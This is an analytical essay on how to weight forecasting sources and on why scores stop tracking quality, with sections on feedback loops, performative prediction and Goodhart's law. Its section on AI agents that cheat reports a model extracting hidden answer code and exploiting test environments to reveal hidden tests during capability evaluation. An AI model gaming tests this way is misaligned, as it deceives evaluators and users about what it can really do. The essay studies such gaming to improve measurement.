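Suppose she tries two carriers once each, not knowing that one is on time 80% of the time and the other 70%. There is a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) that the better carrier is late and the worse one is on time. If she then always books the carrier with the higher hit rate, she will never go back to the better one, because its record stays at 0 out of 1 and the other's hit rate can't fall to zero after a success. For as long as she follows the rule, she will get about ten more late containers in every hundred than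 she would with the better carrier.

Starting from a uniform prior hardly helps. It puts the two carriers at 33% and 67%, and the chance that the worse carrier's estimate ever falls below 33% is only about 1%.

A learner who overrates a source keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but if she underrates a source, she avoids it and doesn't find out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They proposed that caution and resistance to change, which people usually explain by character or culture, can also come from learning itself, when learners repeat whatever has worked.

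Suppose the analyst tries 100 new carriers, all of which are on time 70% of the time. She drops the 30 whose first container is late and gives the other 70 nine more containers each. The dropped carriers have hit rates of 0% and the others average 73%, so the average hit rate across all 100 carriers is 51%. The shortfall doesn't show in her total, because 511 of the 730 containers arrived on time, which is exactly 70%.

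This can happen even if she doesn't drop a carrier completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who use a source less after a bad result. If she gives each of the 30 unlucky carriers one more container, the average record rises to 62%, still well below the true 70%.

### Deliberate exploration

The simplest remedy is to choose at random now and then. Suppose she had the unlucky start with the 80% and 70% carriers, and now books one of the two at random for 10% of her containers. The better carrier gets about five containers in every hundred, so its estimate should reach 70% after about eleven more results, or roughly 220 containers in all. Once she has switched, about five containers in every hundred still go to the worse carrier, and about one more container in every 200 arrives late as a result.

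EXP3, an algorithm by Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, adapts Hedge to cases where she sees only the result of the source she chose. A common version works like this:

1. Pick one source at random, with probabilities equal to the weights.
2. Observe its loss, and divide that loss by the probability of having picked it.
3. Multiply its weight by exp(−*η* × the divided loss), leave the other weights alone, and rescale them all to sum to 1.

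The division is inverse-probability weighting, which corrects for uneven sampling. If she picks a source one time in ten and its loss is 0.49, she records 4.9 that time and zero the other nine, which averages 0.49. Without the division, sources would lose weight just for being consulted often. The original version also makes a small share of picks uniformly at random, so no source's chance of being picked gets too close to zero.

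Seeing less makes the guarantee weaker. Hedge's regret is at most √(2*T* ln *K*), and the corresponding limit for this version of EXP3 is √(2*TK* ln *K*), on average over its random picks. After 1,000 outcomes, the limits are:

| Number of sources | She sees every source's result (Hedge) | She sees only the chosen source's result (EXP3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 81 |
| 100 | 96 | 960 |

A limit of 960 is of little use, because total loss over 1,000 outcomes can't exceed 1,000. An analyst with a hundred possible carriers should shorten the list before she starts exploring.

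With forecasts, she can often avoid the problem. If she asks every tool about every container, she can check each forecast against the actual arrival, including the forecasts she ignored. She pays some fees for this, but it doesn't delay any containers. She can't compare carriers this way, because only one of them can carry each container.

How much exploration she can justify depends on how long she will benefit from it. Suppose her present carrier is on time 70% of the time, and a new one is equally likely to be on time 80% or 50% of the time. Compared with her present carrier, a trial of 20 containers would produce two fewer late ones if the new carrier is good and four more if it's bad, an average of one extra late container. Twenty containers are enough to tell an 80% carrier from a 50% one more than nine times in ten. If she ships another 100 containers afterwards, she can expect about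 four fewer late ones. If she ships only another ten, she can expect about 0.4 fewer, which doesn't make up for the extra late container in the trial.

When a single error could be disastrous, she should try new carriers on cheap cargo first. That limits the damage, but she also learns less, since a carrier that handles furniture well may still ruin a load of vaccines.

### Records that grow with attention

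Some police forces have used software to decide where to patrol, based partly on crimes that earlier patrols discovered. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn contains red balls for one and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of the red district's share of crime.

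If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws, so it never shows that the rates are equal. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the second district. But a rough calculation from average growth rates suggests that, if each district starts with one ball, the second would reach 90% of patrols only after the officer had discovered billions of crimes. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime rates.

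Forgetting old results speeds this up. It keeps the number of balls small, so each new ball changes the shares more, and a district that loses its last ball is never visited again. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with estimated drug crime rates for Oakland, California, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. One district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share climbed towards 100% over 1,000 days.

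Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because they can enter the record without a patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's formula gives that district about 60% of the patrols, fairly close to the correct share. But this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate, wherever the police are.

The urn's basic fault is that it counts discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding more discoveries from the districts visited more often. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. With equal crime rates, the two districts then add balls at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right shares. The same filtering also helped PredPol,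 a commercial policing program, though its predictions remained noisy.

With a 90/10 split, the correction discards 82% of the discoveries. It also assumes that officers discover the same proportion of crime in each district. If they discover twice the proportion in one district because more of its crime happens outdoors, the corrected urn will send two-thirds of the patrols there even when the true crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work without this assumption.

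An analyst who ranked sources by their number of correct answers would make the mistake illustrated by the urn. A tool that got 63 of 90 forecasts right would beat one that got 8 of 10 right. A directory that ranks tools by number of users makes a similar mistake, as does an agent that prefers a tool because its description mentions 100,000 users.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it is about, through people's responses to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such forecasts, called performative predictions, in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property company Zillow, whose estimates of house prices affect what houses sell for.

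Some performative forecasts make themselves true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites work by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing financial options, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

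Suppose a tool flags some containers as likely to be late, and the port moves flagged containers to the back of the queue. Of the flagged containers, 80% are late, compared with 40% of the rest. This makes the tool look skilful, but if the queue alone caused the difference, flagging containers at random would have produced the same results.

To find out, the analyst could record all the flags but hide a random half of them from the port. If 40% of the containers with hidden flags are late, the tool has no skill, and its forecasts came true only because the port acted on them. If 80% are late, the forecasts were accurate regardless of what the port did. If 60% are late, half of the gap between 40% and 80% comes from skill and half from the queue. This works as long as the flagged containers are few enough that moving them hardly delays or speeds up the others.

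She can't learn this from ordinary records if the port acts on every flag, because the flagged containers then differ from the others in whatever features triggered the flag and in how the port treated them.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Herbert Simon and others proved in the 1950s that calibrated forecasts nevertheless exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that algorithms can find them efficiently, even when outcomes respond to forecasts in abrupt and complicated ways. But he also proves that a forecaster can then be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

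As an extreme example, suppose the staff who prepare customs papers work harder on containers that are forecast as more likely to clear, so that a container's chance of clearing always equals the forecast. Anyone's forecasts are then calibrated. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected squared loss of 0.25. Forecasters who always say 100% or always say 0% both have a loss of zero, but every container clears in the first case and none clears in the second.

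If the staff have been following the 50% forecaster, they can't learn from old records that 100% would have been better. Half of those containers cleared, so a forecast of 100% has an average squared loss of 0.5 on them, twice that of the 50% forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor performatively stable if, on the outcomes it produced, no other predictor has a lower loss. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest loss when each predictor is scored on the outcomes it would produce.

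Regret has a similar limitation. It compares the analyst with her best source on the outcomes that occurred, and those outcomes may depend on whom she followed. Her regret could therefore be almost zero even if she keeps following the 50% forecaster.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. One approach, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls the mitigation view, is to model how people will react to a prediction and adjust it accordingly. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects that this treats a permanent condition of applied prediction as a technical fault, and recommends that institutions stay continuously involved instead. For setting weights, it seems more useful to ask first what the forecast is for. If a forecast is supposed to reduce delays, the analyst should check whether delays fall when people see it, even if fewer delays make the forecast look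 wrong.

### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

When outcomes are slow or hard to find, people may judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that a container cleared, and a new source says that it did. She thinks the source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). If it's good, the chance that it agrees with her is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it's useless, the chance is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, its agreement raises her confidence that the source is good from 50% to 62%. After five such agreements on separate questions, she is 92% sure that it's good.

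This arithmetic is correct if she is right nine times out of ten and her errors are independent. But if she got all five beliefs from one faulty newsletter that the source also read, she'll become more confident in the source because it repeats her mistakes, and she would have lost trust in a source that told her the truth. If she had instead compared the five answers with the port's own records, the five errors would have reduced the chance that the source was good from 50% to about 0.03%.

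*A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization* (Olsson, 2013) describes Laputa, a computer model in which people exchange views about a question and update both their opinions and their trust in each other. They trust a source more when it tells them what they expected, and may trust it less when it surprises them. If the members of a group lean the same way at the start, their views become more extreme and they trust each other more. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson have since used simulated Bayesian agents to study communication in social networks.

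The polarisation doesn't depend on an unusual choice of settings. Olsson's *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* discusses later Laputa simulations in which it was very robust. Because the people are simulated, these results don't show how often real groups polarise, but they do show that careful updating isn't enough to prevent it. A group can follow Bayes' rule at every step and still end up very confident in a false belief if its members treat each other's messages as more independent than they are.

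The remedy is to base trust on outcomes that the group's opinions can't affect. The analyst can use agreement as a temporary guide, but she should keep it in a separate column from confirmed results so that she doesn't mistake a year of unchecked agreement for accurate forecasting.

### People and an AI that learn from each other

A language model can create a similar loop on a larger scale, because it learns from people who have been learning from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who each take repeated noisy measurements to estimate an unknown quantity. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people then combine with their own evidence. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes their beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their new beliefs,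 and the cycle repeats.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much weight each side gives the other. If *N* − 1 people each give the AI a weight of *λ*₂, and it gives each of them a weight of *λ*₁, the group locks in on a wrong value when

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. Everyone begins with one measurement's worth of evidence. The AI counts each person's evidence at a fifth of its value, for a total of 20. Each person then counts the AI's 20 at a fifth of its value and gets back 4. On the next round trip the 4 becomes 16, and after ten round trips it is about a million. New measurements arrive much too slowly to outweigh this. If both weights were 0.05, each unit of evidence would come back as a quarter of a unit, the repeated evidence would shrink toward zero, and the group would eventually find the right value.

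"Wrong" here only means not exactly right. With 100 people whose errors are independent, the errors in the early measurements average out quite well. In the example with weights of 0.2, the final error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. The bigger problem is that the group keeps growing more confident without becoming more accurate. If the first measurements shared a mistake, or if much better evidence arrived later, the group would hardly adjust.

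Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano and an "authority" that ran on the same model. The copies started with opinions from a debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and updated them after consulting the authority. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies received no new outside evidence, so the simulation doesn't test whether evidence could have corrected them.

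The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. The trend in their main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, turned downwards after all three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

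Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, because a new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. Randomly altering what some users see would be a better test, and the researchers suggest doing this with a browser extension.

In the model, the loop disappears if people pass on only their own measurements, not the beliefs they formed after listening to the AI. The analyst's team could do something similar by labelling every entry in its shipping log as an observation, a person's judgement or a language model's estimate. The language model should then learn from the observations, and nobody should use its summary of the log to decide whether its past forecasts were right.

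### Learning from success whom to ask

Feedback can also help a group find its best sources. *Self-Assembling Networks* (Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni, 2017) simulates groups of five or twenty inquirers trying to solve a series of problems. Some are much better than others at working out the answer for themselves, called "observing nature" in the model, but at first nobody knows who they are. Each inquirer starts with an urn containing one ball for nature and one for each member of the group. She draws a ball to decide whether to observe nature or ask a colleague. If she gets the right answer, she adds another ball of the same kind.

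In the basic version, asking someone who knows the answer always works. After 200 problems, with 100 rounds on each, the average success rates were as follows:

| | Observing nature alone | In a group of 5 | In a group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inquirers | 50% | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Least reliable quarter | 12.5% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Most reliable quarter | 87.5% | 85.9% | 81.8% |

Weak inquirers gained a great deal, and the strongest lost a little because they spent some of their turns asking worse colleagues. Barrett and colleagues describe that loss as a consequence of finding out who is reliable. The loss was 1.6 percentage points in the small group and 5.7 in the large one, where there were more people to try.

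This is almost the same urn rule as in the patrol model. The patrol system was supposed to divide its visits in proportion to crime, so sending the officer to only one district was a fault. But someone choosing between an 80% source and a 70% source usually wants to end up with the better one every time. The urn also allows some exploration. If the 80% source unluckily fails at the start and the 70% source succeeds, the urn contains one ball for the 80% source and two for the 70% source, so the better source still has a one in three chance of being picked next.

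However, the urn learns slowly when sources are similar. By the same rough calculation as for the patrols, the 80% source would get 90% of the picks only after the 70% source had been right several million times. In the group of twenty, the best inquirer should on average be able to solve about 95% of problems alone, well above the 78.6% that the group achieved. EXP3 would be a better choice for an analyst with only a few hundred containers.

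Unlike the people in Olsson's simulations, the inquirers always find out whether an answer worked. An inquirer who follows a popular but mistaken colleague fails and adds no ball to her urn. The inquirers' abilities also never change, so an old success remains good evidence.

Even in this favourable setting, very few people may check the facts themselves. In the basic version with twenty inquirers, the average inquirer observed nature on only 7% of her turns and otherwise relied on colleagues. When Barrett and colleagues made communication unreliable, so that inquirers sometimes failed to learn the answer from someone who knew it, the share of turns spent observing nature rose to 35%. Average success fell from 78.6% to 64.7%, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that such a group might be more resilient because its success depends on more people's observations.

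## How does a measure of results stop tracking quality?

Unlike the inquirers in that simulation, real sources can often make a wrong answer look right, and they have a reason to try once their weight, and perhaps their income, depends on a score. A score can also stop tracking quality when nobody is trying to cheat.

At a conference in Australia in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved predictably with the rest of the economy, and had started using them to guide policy. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social statistics. He held that the more people use a figure to make decisions,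 the more others are tempted to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor.

Both remarks are loose, and people now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them by what causes the measure to stop tracking the goal. A remedy for one variant may do nothing for another.

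### Four variants

Regressional Goodhart is the problem that the highest scores also tend to be the luckiest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The analyst already applies this correction when she shrinks hit rates towards the group average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when score and quality are correlated among ordinary sources but not among exceptional ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Suppose the analyst finds that, among carriers that are on time 80% to 95% of the time, the more punctual ones also damage less cargo. She then hires a carrier that is on time 99.5% of the time, and it damages more cargo than any of the others because it loads in all weather to stay on schedule.

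In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses automatic judges of language models' answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a judge may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The analyst would make the same mistake if she told her other forecasters to write longer explanations because her best ones do.

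Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. The usual illustration is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. A vendor who works out which ports the analyst checks, and neglects the rest, exploits her score in much the same way.

### What gaming does to the best scores

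A simple model can be used to estimate how much high scores overstate quality. Suppose a source's score is its quality plus noise, where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of scores average 2.67 × √2, or 3.77, above the mean. Quality accounts for half of the score's variance and therefore half of that lead, so these sources' quality averages 1.88 above the mean.

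If sources also differ in how much they inflate their scores by gaming, again with a variance of 1 and independently of the other factors, the score's variance rises to 3 and quality accounts for only a third of it.

| What goes into the score | Average score of the top 1% | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Quality and noise | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Quality, noise and independent gaming | 4.62 | 1.54 |
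| Quality, noise and gaming, with weak sources gaming more | 3.77 | 0.94 |

When gaming is independent of quality, the top scores rise while the sources that earn them get worse. In the last row, gaming and quality have a correlation of −0.5, which seems plausible because weak sources have the most to gain from gaming. The top scores are then exactly the same as before anyone started gaming, but the quality of the sources that earn them has halved, so an analyst who looked only at the scores would not notice the decline.

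Gaming distorts a ranking when some sources do it more than others. If every source inflated its score by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change, just as praise gives no vendor an advantage once they all use it.

Gaming also makes the old correction for luck too small. Before gaming began, the analyst could estimate a source's quality by halving its lead over the average. With independent gaming she should divide the lead by three, but she may not know that gaming has started. If she keeps halving it, she'll expect the top 1% to have a quality of 2.31, when their actual quality is 1.54.

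In the first three rows, and even in the last, a higher score is still a reason to expect higher quality. That depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

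A loophole can have a similar effect. Suppose scores again depend only on quality and noise, except that one source in 1,000, regardless of quality, finds a trick worth 100 points. The top 1% of sources still have an average quality of about 1.72. But the top 0.1% are the ones that found the trick, and their average quality is zero, so an analyst who accepts only the top 0.1% would do as well by choosing at random.

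### Turning away hard cases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on the results of coronary bypass surgery. Such reports can adjust for how ill the patients were, but only for illness recorded in their files. Suppose every patient has a 4% risk of dying according to the files, but the surgeon can tell from examining them that three-quarters have a 2% risk and the rest a 10% risk. By declining the high-risk patients, the surgeon gets a death rate half the expected one without operating any better.

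In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied how report cards affected Medicare patients at risk for cardiac surgery. This group is better to follow than patients who had operations because it can include people whom surgeons turned away. According to a University of Bristol summary of the results, hospitals offered fewer bypasses to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

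The report cards also did some good. More of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* says may be better equipped for complicated cases. The blog Healthcare Economist (2012) interprets this research and a later study by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that public report cards improved quality as well as causing patient selection. But on balance, Dranove and colleagues found higher use of resources and worse health outcomes, particularly for the sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did harm "at least in the short run", which leaves open whether better risk adjustment or more time would have changed the result.

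Counting every refusal as a failure might work for container forecasts, where an analyst could record a refusal as a forecast of 50%. It would be dangerous in surgery, because surgeons would have a reason to operate on patients who are too ill for it. A hospital's score could instead cover everyone who arrives with the condition, whatever treatment they get. A surgeon would then gain nothing by steering a patient away from surgery to a worse treatment.

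### Publishing only the best try

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, and the gap between two language models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

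*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they acknowledge that its models also compete on the site.

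To measure what a company could gain from luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that may publish whichever score is higher benefits from that noise.

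Arena has a stronger case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' figures are inconsistent, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, Arena objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that this choice drives the result. Arena ran its own simulation based on real votes and estimated that the best of 50 identical models gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

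A rough calculation supports Arena here. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equal models should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, which is far below 100.

But companies test versions that differ, not 50 identical ones, and Arena argues that helping them find the best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes, but Llama 4 gives some reason to doubt that. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

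Training on Arena's data may widen the gap. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of that data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain in human votes could be quite different. Both could be right. The experiment shows that a model can improve at one kind of test without improving much in general, but it doesn't show how large the effect on Arena would be.

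Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best one. Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. Companies that want a score on the leaderboard before the official release must also confirm in writing that they tested the same model they intend to release.

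However, the later policy *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several private versions and shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently, and for a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because luck in earlier votes doesn't carry over to new ones, but they can't remove the advantage of picking the version that voters like best. While the losing scores stay private, outsiders can't tell how many attempts a high score took.

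### Neglecting what nobody scores

Sources can also raise their scores by moving effort away from work that the scores don't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 as a problem of pay. When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well, stronger rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can then be better than rewarding only the measurable tasks.

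Suppose a vendor has ten hours a week to divide between making forecasts accurate, which the analyst scores, and warning her about out-of-date shipping data, which she doesn't. If the value to her of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, five hours on each gives a total value of 4.47. A vendor who cares only about the score will spend all ten hours on accuracy, which gives 3.16. Measuring accuracy more precisely won't help. A flat fee removes the vendor's reason to neglect the warnings, but it also removes a reason to work hard on the forecasts.

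If weights determine how much business a source gets, they reward sources for scoring well. An analyst who sends all her business to the top scorer gives vendors a much stronger reason to neglect unscored work than one who divides it more evenly. This is a reason, independent of estimation error, to make weights differ only modestly between sources.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a measure that left out part of the quality it was meant to track. The measure, called steerability, rates AI agents and used to check only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. On September 30, 2026, Arena began judging every turn it could, so that avoiding mistakes counts too. In October it fixed a similar fault in its measure of how agents handle command-line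 errors, and many models changed rank. There is no evidence that developers had exploited either fault, but anyone training a model to do well on the old measures would have had little reason to prevent mistakes.

### Tampering with the outcome

None of these methods changes the outcome itself, but a source with enough at stake may be able to. In April 2026, people on the prediction market Polymarket were betting on each day's highest temperature in Paris, as recorded by a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* describes sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C on the evenings of April 6 and April 15, each setting the day's high.

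On April 15 the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day attracted more than twice the usual amount.

The French forecasting office inspected the station and complained to the police about tampering. Later that month, Allyn (2026) reported an investigation in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, so the tampering was still only suspected. Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget.

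A false outcome also distorts the records of people who had no part in it. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance of passing 20°C on April 15 would have had a squared loss of 0.0025 if the station had recorded the 18.8°C high. With 21.9°C on record, the loss is 0.90. A system that learned weights from these readings would shift weight from the honest forecaster towards anyone who knew about the heat.

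Another prediction market, Kalshi, arranged in August 2026 to verify the outcomes of some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*, says such bets are harder to trade on with inside information because people have so little control over the weather. The Paris case suggests that people may have more control over thermometer readings than over the weather itself.

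### AI agents that cheat

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, where a model deliberately manipulates a score, in their 2022 experiments because they thought the models weren't capable enough. They warned that this might change. By June 2026, cheating was so common that METR couldn't get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the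 hidden tests. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

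None of these treatments is neutral. Counting a cheat as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving it out creates a selection effect, and here it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

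The best rule depends on what the number is for. Someone worried about what a model could do at its most capable should take the higher figures seriously. For setting weights, I think the usual rule is better, because a customer who asks for working software has no use for a program that passes the tests without working. METR also points out that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the analyst should record cheating in her own set-up rather than assume METR's rate applies.

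Punishing detected cheating turns the detected rate into another measure that can fail. Suppose the checks catch 90 out of 100 attempts, and developers train the model until it stops making those 90. The detected rate falls to zero, but the model still makes the ten attempts that the checks miss. Similarly, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse conduct too. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior.

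### When the scorer is wrong

A faulty scorer can rank sources wrongly even if none of them cheats. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard coding benchmark, gives models real software problems and runs tests on their fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes, which they had probably seen in training.

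OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A few months later OpenAI audited that test too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' logs of past changes.

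If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the faulty ones to reach 80.3%. The top scores therefore depend partly on faulty tasks, though this doesn't prove cheating, since an honest solution may happen to satisfy a vague task. Artificial Analysis's decision gives the audits some independent support, but more outside confirmation would be useful because OpenAI's own models compete on these tests.

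The faults matter more as models improve, so this is a good example of extremal Goodhart. Suppose no model can honestly pass the faulty 30% of tasks. A model that solves half of the sound tasks scores 35% and one that solves 60% of them scores 42%, so the ranking is right. Later, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%. A rival that solves only 80% of the sound tasks, but has memorised accepted answers to half of the faulty ones, scores 71% and ranks first.

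### Which remedy fits which variant

Hidden tests work against sources that prepare for particular questions, so they are mainly a remedy for adversarial Goodhart. They are hard to keep hidden, because every score the analyst reports back reveals a little about the questions, and a vendor who can submit 50 versions can tune a tool to a test without seeing it. Sol accessed some hidden material directly. Secrecy also does not reduce noise, and it makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to spot.

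Using several measures helps against more of the variants, as long as the measures have different weaknesses. In the top-1% model, averaging two scores with independent noise raises the quality of the chosen sources from 1.88 to 2.18 when nobody is gaming. With gaming, quality rises from 1.54 to 2.01 if the gaming affects only one of the two scores, but only to 1.69 if it affects both equally. A second measure can also reveal extremal failures, as a damage rate would have for the carrier that loaded in all weathers.

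Averaging is a poor defence against a large error in one measure. A trick that adds 100 points to one score still adds 50 to the average of two. The median of three scores is safer, since a source would have to find a trick on two of them. Bets on the Paris temperature would be harder to rig if they depended on the median of three weather stations. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, so its bets still depended on a single station.

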